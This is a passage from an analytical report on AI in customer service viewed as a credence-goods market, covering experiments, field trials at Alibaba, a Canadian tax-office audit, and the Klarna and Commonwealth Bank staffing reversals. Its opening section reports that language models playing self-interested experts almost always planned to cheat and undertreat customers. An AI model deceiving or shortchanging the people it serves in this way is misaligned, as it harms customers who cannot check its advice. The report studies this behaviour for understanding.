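In the one-off markets, GPT-5.1 behaved much like the older model. Experts with no stated objective, and those told to maximise their own payoff, always intended to cheat when the rules allowed it. Without an institution, AI customers went only to experts who maximised the combined payoff, and those experts set prices so low that they lost money. Liability again brought every customer into the market.

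The newer AI customers were more willing to buy, but no better at spotting a bad deal. Under verifiability, they all chose experts with no stated objective, whose prices averaged 4 and 7. Those prices leave a margin of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a customer should expect the cheap treatment and an average payoff of 1, which is less than 1.6. They all avoided the self-interested experts, whose prices of 5 and 9 left equal margins but who would also have cheated them. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI customers look mostly at how low the prices are and hardly at the incentives they give the expert.

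Repeating the rounds got customers to buy but did little to reduce cheating. With self-interested experts and no institution, prices fell over the first few rounds and almost all customers were buying from the fourth round on, but the experts kept undertreating nearly everyone. The expected income in such a market is 12 a round, an efficiency of about 32% on the scale used for the 2011 results. Markets whose experts were instructed to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff averaged more than 80%, although the experts often lost money.

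When customers could recognise individual experts, total income fell from about 15 a round to 9.75 with self-interested experts and rose from about 15 to 20 with experts who had no stated objective. I would not read much into either change, because the incomes are too high for the amount of cheating. Four undertreated customers produce only 12 a round on average when half of the problems are big, so a market can reach 15 only if its customers draw more small problems than expected. The rates of cheating are better evidence. Undertreatment fell from nearly 100% to 87% among experts with no stated objective when customers could recognise them, and stayed at 100% among self-interested experts.

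On this evidence, a newer model is no more honest by default. However, the two models come from different companies, so any difference between them may have nothing to do with age. The 2026 markets also had no human customers. GPT-5.1 is a year old, and neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Experts who avoid a decision aid

AI can also advise experts instead of replacing them. In *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024), the experts differ in skill. Weak experts diagnose correctly half the time and strong ones three-quarters of the time, but customers cannot tell them apart. After ten rounds, the experts can rent an algorithm that raises accuracy to as much as 90%. Customers pay for it through higher prices and can see who has rented it.

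Weak experts rented the algorithm 73% of the time and strong ones only 45%. Strong experts gain less from it, but that does not explain the gap, because there was no such gap when experts could spend the same money on improving their own skill. The more likely reason is that strong experts did not want to look as though they needed help. A second experiment, with 312 people, supports this. In the first round with the algorithm, 52% of strong experts and 90% of weak ones rented it when the market was going to continue. When that round was the last, the figures were 67% and 79%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

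The fear that renting would look like weakness was largely misplaced. When Erlei and Meub asked the customers in the continuing market, 51% saw renting as a sign of skill and 32% as a sign of weakness. Most experts also expected customers to see renting favourably, and the gap between strong and weak experts came almost entirely from those who did not expect this.

Customers usually don't see the agent-assist tool in a service centre, so this motive is probably weaker there than in a doctor's surgery. The experiment also suggests that such tools may achieve little by themselves. Experts treated more customers correctly once they could rent the algorithm, but after deducting its cost, the market's efficiency rose only from 61% to 63%. Many experts did not use the algorithm, and it did not stop the others from cheating.

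### Ratings and self-diagnosis

To protect themselves without help from the law, customers can look up how an expert treated other people or try to work out the answer on their own. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested both approaches on real computer repair shops in Germany.

The researchers loosened the memory modules in a set of identical laptops, so that the machines beeped and would not start. Pushing the modules back in fixes the problem. A website that interprets the beeps listed the memory as the most likely cause, followed by the main board. Undercover customers took the laptops to 119 shops after an email, which in some cases included a guess about the fault or a price limit.

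| What the email added | Average repair price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| A limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | €85, or €67 without one bill for €450 |
| A limit of €200 | €87 |

Guessing correctly did not save customers any money, while guessing wrong was expensive. The shops were probably not making honest mistakes, since 28 of 30 shops in a later survey called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose. Shops also claimed unnecessary repairs in 22% of the cases with a wrong guess or a high limit, compared with 7% of the others. A customer who reads the website cannot know which guess is right, so on average it is better not to offer one.

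Ratings worked better. The researchers presented 58 repair shops in Berlin with the same fault. Those with above-average ratings charged €43 on average and the rest charged €60. Reviewers could not judge price and rarely mentioned it, but their comments, mostly on friendliness and whether the repair worked, were still a guide to it. This held only for reviews that Yelp recommended as reliable. Among those it had filtered out, more praise went with higher prices.

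I doubt this would carry over to assistants. A mechanic's rudeness may well be a sign of dishonesty, but an assistant is equally polite whether its answer is right or wrong. Few people choose a bank for the accuracy of its webchat, and a bank's rating also reflects its app, branches and interest rates.

The wider evidence on reputation is not encouraging either. Kerschbamer and colleagues report that reputation made the market in the 2011 experiment more efficient only when there was neither liability nor verifiability, and then only by increasing trade. A study of undercover visits to garages found almost no evidence that mechanics behaved better when their reputation was at stake.

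### Second opinions, including the customer's own AI

A customer might instead ask another expert. In one German field test, telling a computer shop that someone else had already looked at the machine neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that shops assumed such customers were tired of searching and likely to accept the next offer. In another test, overtreatment fell only slightly when patients told a dentist that they were waiting for an online opinion on their X-ray.

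AI makes a second opinion almost free. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a market in which a single expert recommends a treatment and the customer can pay to check the recommendation before accepting it. Customers gain nothing from the market if checking is free or too expensive to be worthwhile, but they do gain at costs in between. When checking costs something, a customer can credibly threaten to reject a high price without checking. The expert then has to cut the price until checking is worthwhile, and the customer keeps the saving. When checking is free, the customer can't credibly make this threat, so the expert can charge the full value of the treatment.

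That last result depends on having only one expert, who charges for the treatment. A bank that answers questions for free has no such price to raise, so its customers should gain more from being able to check advice for free than customers in the model do. For the bank's customers, the accuracy of the check matters most.

Suppose a bank's assistant answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, and the customer's own AI makes its mistakes independently. If the customer's AI is right 95% of the time, it corrects about 14 of the 15 wrong answers and disputes about 4 of the right ones, which would help the customer a great deal. If it is right only 43% of the time, as general models were in the test of financial questions Randall reported, it corrects about 6 wrong answers and disputes about 48 right ones. Customers would soon learn to ignore it, or would act on its bad advice. In practice, the two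 systems' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both may have read the same outdated web page.

A good check would protect customers but do little to make the bank more careful. A customer who catches a mistake before acting on it has no claim, as with Mr O and the Barclays script. The bank might even take less care if it knew its customers were checking.

### When the expert is honestly wrong

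Neither the standard game nor the model behind it includes honest mistakes. The AI experts cheated because they calculated that it was profitable, and in most cases they had been instructed to make money. An objective that gave more weight to customers' interests would not stop an assistant from getting a cancellation fee wrong by mistake.

The game is easy to adapt. Let *a* be the probability that the expert reads a problem correctly and then treats it accordingly. Misreading a big problem loses 10 and saves 4. Misreading a small one wastes 4. The average loss per misreading is therefore 5, and each customer produces an income of

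*6 − 5(1 − a)*

At 85% accuracy this comes to 5.25 per customer, or 21 for the market instead of 24. That loss of 3 is much smaller than the 12 lost when a perfectly informed expert undertreats everyone. Giving all customers the expensive treatment produces 4 each, so sorting them is worthwhile if accuracy is above 60%. In a service centre, where the expensive treatment is a human agent, an assistant that picked out the hard queries 85% of the time would be well worth having, provided it passed them to an agent.

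The firm has to want to hand them over, and here the laboratory version of liability is unrealistically strong. The experimenters removed undertreatment as an option, whereas a court can only make the firm pay afterwards. An expert who is sure that a problem is big saves 4 by undertreating it, while the customer loses 10, so undertreating is profitable unless the expert bears at least 40% of the customer's loss. At the 10% share in the earlier example, it is still profitable.

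Even a firm that bore the whole loss would still make mistakes. At 85% accuracy, a query that looks easy has a 15% chance of being hard. Letting the assistant answer it costs 2 plus an expected 1.5 in compensation, less than the 6 for a human agent. The firm would rightly keep using the assistant, and 7.5% of all customers would receive compensation for an answer that did not solve their problem.

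That payment depends on what customers notice. Players in the laboratory see what they earned, so an undertreated customer knows that the treatment failed. In the decision-aid experiment, where the failure could be an honest misdiagnosis, undertreated customers were up to 38 percentage points more likely to switch experts in the next round. Customers hardly reacted to overtreatment, which solved their problem and was much harder to spot. Many wrong answers from a bank are just as hard to spot, so its customers may be even slower to leave than the players were.

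## Field experiments in customer service centres

Unlike the experimenters who run a laboratory market, a company that tests software in its own service centre usually doesn't know the right answer to every problem. It therefore records how long each conversation took, how the customer rated it and whether the customer came back. Researchers have used such records, covering millions of conversations, to study AI in customer service. Most studied agent-assist tools, which suggest replies to a human agent who decides what to say. There is much less evidence on assistants that answer customers directly.

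### Suggested replies in technical support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 human agents, mostly in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small American businesses using a large company's software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. The AI tool they studied suggested replies and links to technical documents, but suggested nothing when it had too little training data for a situation. It ran on an early GPT model, which the tool's developer trained further on past conversations labelled by outcome and by whether a top agent had handled them.

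The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could train the agents to use it. Some agents therefore had it months before others on the same team, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised experiment. A small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

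With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, up 0.30 from an average of 1.97. They finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the gain therefore came from handling more chats.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, and new agents with the tool did as well after two months as those without it did after six. The most skilled fifth did not improve, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. This is probably because the tool had learned from the best agents and passed their habits on to everyone else. The best agents had little to learn from it, and may sometimes have accepted an easy suggestion when they could have written something better.

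"Resolved" here means that the company's records counted the problem as solved by the agent. Satisfaction is the percentage of randomly surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. These measures suit technical support quite well, because customers who cannot log in soon find out whether the advice worked. For them, the advice is closer to an experience good than a credence good. Customers who ask about a cancellation fee have no similar way to check the answer.

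### Suggested replies about refunds

Shoppers on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace, ask questions more like an airline passenger's, such as whether they can get a refund and who pays for the return. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment there in early 2024 with 5,940 human agents, all in their first year. Alibaba gave a random half of them a tool that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

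Agents with the tool identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Their average rating rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. These figures include agents who ignored the tool, and agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the tool in every chat would have raised ratings by about 0.18.

Customers came back with the same issue within three days after 38% of chats, and giving agents the tool made no difference to that rate. The estimate rules out a change of more than about half a percentage point. A better-worded reply did not change what Alibaba's rules allowed an agent to offer.

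As in technical support, the tool helped the weaker agents and hurt the best ones. Ratings rose by 0.81 for the fifth of agents rated lowest beforehand and fell by 0.28 for the fifth rated highest. Customers of the highest-rated agents also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted the best agents' routine. The best agents who used it spent longer in other customers' chats between messages and replied more slowly.

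The size of the gains and losses in ratings should be treated with some caution, because agents tend to improve after a bad month and do worse after a good one anyway. Among the lowest-rated agents with the tool, average ratings rose by 0.80 from one period to the next. This is almost exactly the effect that the study attributes to the tool, which implies that they would have improved little or not at all without it.

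### Fast replies after a failed chatbot

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Agents received an agent-assist tool on many different dates, and the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* describe checks that the timing was random. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the tool made replies 22% faster, and a language model rated the agents' messages as more informative and especially more empathetic. The researchers estimate that a new agent would reply about 70% faster with the tool.

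Very quick replies from human agents backfired with customers who had just come from a chatbot that failed to help them. The speed made these customers suspect that they were still talking to software, and their messages became less positive. A longer delay improved their mood, so the same reply could please or annoy them depending on how quickly it arrived.

The tool also improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, because it helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives. This presumably pleased the company, but whether it was good for the customers depends on whether they needed the subscription, which their mood doesn't show. The tool hardly improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints, for instance about deliveries that kept going wrong, because agents could not fix the deliveries through chat.

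### An assistant that answers customers itself

Few controlled studies let software answer customers and compare the results with those of human agents. An older one, *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), tested chatbots on scripted sales calls. The chatbots sold as much as proficient workers when they did not disclose that they were chatbots, but purchases fell by almost 80% when they disclosed it at the start of the call. Sales do not measure whether customers got good advice.

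*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment at Alibaba, the closest study to this report's question. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI assistant answer standard questions for 302 randomly chosen human agents, while 345 others answered everything themselves. Only about 6% of chats were standard enough to qualify. Each agent with the assistant supervised its chats while serving other customers, and could take over at any time. Monitoring software called the agent in if the query was beyond the assistant or the customer seemed frustrated.

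On the standard questions, chats were 16.8% shorter and customers' ratings were 0.41 lower. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change. Agents with the assistant could give more attention to their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.09. Because there were many more of these customers, average ratings across all chats hardly changed.

The researchers then matched 11,069 of the assistant's chats with similar ones that human agents had handled from the start.

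| What happened in the chat | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human agent took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Software called an agent because the query was too hard | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called an agent because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
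| Agent stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points lower, weak evidence |

The containment rate was therefore 35%, on questions that Alibaba had picked as suitable for software. Weighting each drop in ratings by its share of chats suggests that about two-thirds of the overall fall came from chats that no human agent took over. Since those customers came back no more often than usual, Wang and colleagues think they disliked the assistant's manner rather than its solutions. If so, the assistant's advice was about as good as a human agent's, but customers rated the assistant lower.

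That reading may be too favourable to the assistant. The chats that nobody took over had gone smoothly enough not to set off an alarm, so they were probably easier than the human agents' chats in the comparison. Matching on features such as the type of issue and the time of day cannot fully correct for this. The same problem makes human agents look worse in the third row, because the customers there were already annoyed when the agent joined. The overall comparison between the two randomly assigned groups does not have this weakness.

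### Outcomes that customers can feel

The table sorts the main results by whether a customer could have noticed the change.

| Study | What customers could feel | Nearest thing to a measure of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Shorter chats, satisfaction unchanged | Share of issues resolved, no clear change |
| Ni and colleagues | Slightly shorter chats, slightly higher ratings, repeat contacts unchanged | Whether the tool and the agent put the issue in the same category |
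| Zhang and Narayandas | Faster and warmer replies, mood often better | A language model's rating of how informative messages were |
| Wang and colleagues | Shorter chats, lower ratings, repeat contacts unchanged | None |

None of these results is based on checking whether the answers were correct. Both Alibaba studies describe repeat contact as an objective measure of quality, and it is harder to influence with politeness than a rating. But it misses errors that customers never notice, such as a wrongly refused refund. It also counts a correct answer as a failure if the customer gets in touch again because the parcel is late.

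Researchers can check the accuracy of advice directly, as they did in a Los Angeles trial with caseworkers who answered questions about public benefits such as Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that an agent-assist chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases. This is the best evidence in this section that a tool can improve the advice itself as well as the conversation around it. However, accuracy in a trial may differ from accuracy at work, and in a 14-week pilot the caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

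### How often human agents are wrong

An automated assistant's mistakes count against it only to the extent that people would have made fewer. *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*, by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, reports how often human agents at the federal tax office made mistakes. Auditors called the agency 167 times between February and May 2025 and asked general questions about tax and benefits.

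| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |

These callers also waited an average of 33 minutes to speak to someone. The agency nevertheless reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, a figure that would not measure the accuracy of the advice even if every caller had been surveyed. According to Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds*, the figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who never got through.

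The agency's incentives were much like those of the managers who reward short calls. Accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's evaluation score, and keeping to a schedule counted for more.

Suppose the human agents in the earlier cost example were wrong 46% of the time, the error rate on Canadian business tax, instead of 5%. With $100 of harm per error, each contact would cost the firm and its customers $52, compared with $15.50 for an assistant that was wrong 15% of the time. Replacing the staff would cut costs and improve the advice, so the firm would choose the better option even if it bore none of the harm.

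The Canadian figures are not a good guide to every service centre. The auditors asked general questions about tax rules, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that agents were much more accurate when answering questions about a caller's own account. Many questions to a bank or an airline are of that kind. But the audit shows that human agents can be wrong very often without their employer or their customers doing much about it.

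The agency's chatbot, Charlie, was not much better. According to the audit, as quoted by member of parliament Anthony Housefather at a committee hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five of six. Six questions are far too few to rank the tools precisely, since a chatbot that is right half the time could easily get only two of six.

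A later version scored about 90% in the agency's tests, compared with 70% for the version then in use, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The agency could not say exactly how many of the public's questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

The case for automation has grown stronger since these trials. The technical support tool dates from before ChatGPT, and Alibaba's assistant from 2024. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and would surely finish many of the conversations that Alibaba's had to hand over. An assistant is also easier to check and correct than a large staff. A firm can test it on the same thousand questions after every update, and fixing a mistake fixes it for all customers, while correcting one human agent helps only that agent's later callers.

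A more capable model still depends on the information the firm gives it. If the firm's page on cancellation fees is out of date, a better model may only explain the wrong fee more clearly, and will do so to everyone who asks. Being able to test an assistant also helps little if the firm has no reason to test it.

### Assisting and replacing human agents

Unlike an assistant that answers customers alone, a tool that assists a human agent can pass on a mistake only if the agent lets it through. Agents in these trials used a minority of the suggestions, following 38% of them in technical support and using one in about 22% of chats in the refund trial. Most customers in the assisted groups therefore still got largely human advice, which may be one reason the effects on quality were so small.

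Agents ignored most suggestions, but there was little sign that they were filtering out the bad ones. Ni and colleagues compared the issue each suggestion was about with the category that the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that didn't. These rates imply that roughly 35% of all suggestions, and about 31% of those that agents used, were mismatches. The measure is crude, since it relies on keywords and counts some vague suggestions as mismatches.

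The best agents may have been slightly better at spotting poor suggestions. They used mismatched suggestions 21% less often than matching ones, while the lowest-rated agents used them only 8% less often. Ni and colleagues regard the groups as similar because the gap is about four percentage points for the best agents and three for the lowest-rated. The lowest-rated agents also used the tool about twice as often overall. The agents who gain most from suggestions may therefore be the least able to tell when one is wrong.

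How much a human check is worth depends on the share of errors it catches. In the earlier example, an assistant costs $0.50 a contact and is wrong 15% of the time, at $100 of harm per error. Suppose that a human agent who reviews its answers brings the cost to $6, and correctly fixes a share *d* of the errors without spoiling any right answers. The check then pays for itself if

*15% × d × $100 > $5.50*

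so the agent has to catch at least 37% of the errors. An agent who let every right answer through, and wrong ones only 16% less often, which was the gap in the refund trial, would prevent $2.40 of harm per contact. For society as a whole, it would be better to let the assistant answer alone. If it were wrong only 8% of the time, the agent would have to catch 69% of its errors, so better models make a mediocre check even harder to justify. With $1,000 at stake, however, as in some mortgage questions, catching 4% of the original assistant's errors would be enough.

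Calling in a human agent only when something goes wrong is cheaper, but it depends on detecting the problem. Alibaba's monitoring software looked for queries beyond the assistant's abilities and for frustrated customers. A customer who is content with a confident wrong answer may well trigger neither check. The human supervisors could also step in on their own judgement, and did so in 12% of chats, but they were serving other customers at the same time.

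On the evidence so far, assisting human agents makes service faster and at least as pleasant on average, and the Los Angeles trial suggests that it can also make the advice more accurate. The supervised assistant at Alibaba saved more time on the chats it handled but received lower ratings, and nobody measured whether its answers were right. Assisting agents has a clear advantage in advice quality only where the agent knows enough to overrule the tool, because an agent who passes on every suggestion adds cost without making the answers more reliable.

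Agents who work with a tool can still acquire that knowledge. During software outages in the technical support study, agents who had been using the tool still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. But if a firm lets an assistant handle all the easy questions, new agents lose the work they learn from. Wang and colleagues warn that people who only supervise an assistant may gradually become less familiar with customers' problems and lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

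## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: cutting service staff and reversing

Few firms that replace human agents publish a controlled trial, so outsiders must judge the change from the company's announcements and its employees' accounts. Two of the best-known examples are Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, and Commonwealth Bank, the largest bank in Australia. Both said that software was doing the work of service staff, and both later changed course. They reversed different decisions for different reasons, though news reports often pair them as proof that such plans fail. There is no public sign that either company changed course because someone had checked the software's answers.

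### Klarna's first month

Klarna launched an assistant powered by OpenAI in early 2024 and announced the first month's results in February. The announcement, which appears in full in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, made these claims:

- The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats.
- It was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents.
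- Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.
- Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.
- Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

Klarna also expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

The figure of 700 is plausible. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people who serve one customer at a time. But human agents often handle several chats at once, part of the 11 minutes may have been waiting time, and some customers would not have asked if they had had to wait for a person.

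Klarna's expected profit works out at about $1.45 per conversation if the first month's volume continued all year, much less than the $5.50 saved per contact in the earlier worked example. With that example's invented error figures, Klarna would gain from the switch only if it bore less than about 15% of the harm. It would still gain if customers detected one error in ten and it compensated them in full.

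Klarna's assistant handles refunds, returns, cancellations, payment disputes and invoice errors. It also tells customers how much they can spend and why. Customers soon find out whether it gave them the right date for a refund, but they have nothing to compare its explanation of a spending limit with.

### Fewer repeat inquiries

Of these figures, only the fall in repeat inquiries is evidence about whether the assistant's answers were correct, and it is weak evidence. Klarna attributed the fall to the assistant being "more accurate in errand resolution". The Decoder, a news site about AI, went further and reported that the error rate had fallen by 25%.

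But as in the Alibaba trials, fewer repeat inquiries do not necessarily mean fewer errors, because some customers who did not come back may have accepted a wrong answer or given up.

The fall could also reflect which questions the assistant answered. Suppose easy questions lead to a repeat inquiry 10% of the time and hard ones 40%, whoever answers them. If two-thirds of questions are easy, the overall rate is 20%. An assistant that answered only the easy ones would have a rate of 10%, half the old average, without answering any question better than a human agent. Klarna did not explain in its announcement which conversations it had compared. The randomised trial at Alibaba avoided this problem, and repeat contacts did not clearly change in it.

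Fifteen months later, in May 2025, a Klarna spokesperson gave the same figure to CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, saying that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. Klarna may have measured the rate again and got the same result, or the spokesperson may have been repeating the first month's figure.

### Lower costs and more human agents

That month, Klarna reported that customer service had cost it $0.19 per transaction in the first quarter of 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier. The assistant cannot have been responsible for the whole 40% fall, because the comparison starts in early 2023, about a year before the assistant launched. The cost per transaction also depends on how often customers need help. If Klarna's app became easier to use and fewer purchases led to questions, that cost would fall even if each conversation cost the same.

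In the same month, Klarna said it was hiring human agents again and that customers should always be able to speak to a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given cost too much weight relative to quality. Klarna had already told customers in its February 2024 announcement that they could choose a live agent, so the real change was the hiring.

Siemiatkowski's admission and Klarna's claim that customer satisfaction had held steady could both be true, because average satisfaction can barely change when only a small group gets poor service. If satisfaction falls by 20 points among the 5% of customers with a difficult problem and stays the same among the rest, the average falls by only one point. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that satisfaction had probably held up because the assistant was handling the easy questions.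 A more worrying possibility is that customers were satisfied with wrong answers.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, was more critical when CX Dive covered the subject again in November 2025. She said Klarna had laid off people who knew the business well. She also said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Such complaints are good evidence that an assistant is unhelpful, but they are much less useful for judging how often it is wrong.

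By then Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with doing the work of 853 full-time human agents and saving $60 million. But Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. Both can be true, because the savings are measured against what human agents would have cost, and Klarna had 32% more active customers than a year before. Quarterly spending per active customer fell from about 49 cents to 44.

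Hiring human agents again does not explain most of the rise in spending either. Klarna spent $51 million in the first quarter of 2025, before it announced the hiring in May.

Leggett wondered how much of the claimed saving was for the benefit of investors, because Klarna first sold shares to the public in September 2025. That is a reason for caution about both the satisfaction scores and the $60 million, which Klarna calculated itself.

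### Did Klarna's experiment fail?

Klarna estimated that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, which is not the number it dismissed. *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers"; Chum, 2026) presents the figure as layoffs in its headline and gives a version of the popular account, in which Klarna replaced its staff with AI, found that it didn't work and hired people back. Klarna did lay off workers and pause hiring, according to CX Dive, and its whole workforce, including departments that never dealt with customers, shrank by about 39% between 2023 and May 2025.

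Klarna did not scale back the assistant when it started hiring people again. The assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries in February 2024 and the same share in May 2025. Its workload then grew by 22%, to the equivalent of 853 human agents by November. Klarna's customer base was also growing quickly, so the increase is stronger evidence that the assistant kept its existing role than that it was taking over harder questions.

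Klarna had grown to 122 million active customers by the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026), and it is giving software more to do. In November it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage. In *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna advertised the assistant as finding the best product and price and then making the purchase. Like the bicycle buyer in Emons and Lenhard's model, customers will find it hard to judge whether the product was the best.

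The human service that Klarna restored also differs from what it had before. Siemiatkowski described an "Uber type" workforce, and according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, he envisioned AI providing basic support and human staff providing a premium service. This choice works well for customers who know that their problem is complicated, but does little for those who think their question is simple and get a simple, wrong answer.

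Klarna therefore abandoned its plan to keep reducing the number of human agents, although the assistant did cut costs. It is much less clear whether customers got worse advice. The chief executive's admission suggests that some did, but he runs the company that made the change, and nobody outside it has published a test of the assistant's answers against Klarna's rules.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

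The evidence about Commonwealth Bank came largely from its employees. In June 2025 the bank put a voice bot on its customer inquiry line. The bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries would let its staff concentrate on complex ones that "need empathy and experience".

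In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. In a notice to its members, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, the union attributed 45 of the cuts to the bank's voice bot and called this the first example of jobs lost directly to AI. The bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Employees told the union that calls were in fact rising. Managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union complained that the bank would not disclose its call volumes and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

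The bank reversed its decision in August, before a hearing set for the 25th. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

### Could both sides have been right about the calls?

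Many reports treated the reversal as proof that the voice bot had failed. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) called the bank's claim about lower call volumes false. It is also unclear whether the bot had actually cut calls by 2,000. Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank insisted it had, but The Market Online described 2,000 as the reduction the bank had expected.

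The bank and its staff could both have been right. Suppose the bot handled 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have reached a person, while customers made 5,000 more calls a week for some other reason. The bot would have done what the bank claimed, and staff would still have had 3,000 more calls to answer. This reading fits the account in the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, in which managers admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would last for several months.

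The bot's effect would have been hard to see in any case. The bank's service centre takes about 50,000 phone calls a day (Tarre 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*). If call volume was similar in 2025, a fall of 2,000 calls a week would have been less than 1% of the total, and normal weekly variation could easily have hidden it.

Even a reduction of 2,000 calls a week would not have been enough to justify 45 job cuts. That is 44 calls a week per job, or about 50 minutes per call for someone working 38 hours a week. Information Age put the bank's service-centre staff at 2,400. At 50,000 calls a day, each would handle between 100 and 150 calls a week, depending on whether the phones are equally busy at weekends, so 2,000 calls would be the work of 14 to 19 people. The bank may have expected the bot to save time in other ways, such as by sending callers to the right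 specialist at the first attempt. But this calculation would have given a manager reason to doubt the number of cuts even if the bot was working perfectly.

When the bank announced the cuts, it also had about 220 vacancies for customer-facing jobs in its retail business, and it said it would look for other roles for the affected staff. The planned saving in wages may therefore have been less than 45 salaries.

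### Why the dispute tested the staffing and not the advice

In Australia, a job is redundant when the employer no longer needs anyone to do it, so the dispute depended on how much work there was. According to People Matters, a publication for human-resources managers, the union argued that the bank was not open about how it had chosen the jobs and questioned whether the technology justified the cuts. Call records, rosters and overtime payments could settle much of the dispute, so neither side needed to find out whether callers had received correct answers.

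A bad assistant could even have strengthened the bank's case. If it had confidently told thousands of customers that an incorrect fee was correct, those who believed it would not have rung again, calls would have fallen, and the jobs would have become redundant. The tribunal would have had no reason to object on the customers' behalf. If its answers had been obviously useless, customers would have rung back, and the extra work would have helped the union.

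This voice bot was less dangerous than that because it mainly directed calls. A customer who rings about a mortgage and reaches the credit-card team notices within a minute. The bot's mistakes mostly made work for staff, and the dispute was well suited to revealing that kind of failure.

The union also used the tribunal to get information from the bank. It brought another case over 283 technology jobs after noticing that the bank was advertising posts with the same titles in India. According to the Finance Sector Union's *We've held CBA to account*, the bank had to explain the cuts in writing and answer employees' questions. The bank's review then found that jobs in India were replacing two of the Australian ones, and it withdrew 30 advertisements there. A customer who suspects that an assistant gives wrong answers has no comparable way to make the bank disclose the assistant's error rate.

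### Employees as witnesses

Klarna judged its own service and decided what to publish. Commonwealth Bank's employees could contradict the bank because they were taking the extra calls. They knew within weeks that the bank's figures were incomplete, long before any customer could have. A customer who waits longer than usual cannot tell whether the whole service is under strain or the phones are just busy that day.

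Employees can also sometimes judge the advice. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years, helped test a chatbot's responses before losing her job in the July cuts. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said, according to ITPro. She chose not to return after the reversal. Someone in her position, unlike a customer, knows the right answers and has seen the software's answers to the same questions. She objected to the job losses, however, not to the quality of the answers.

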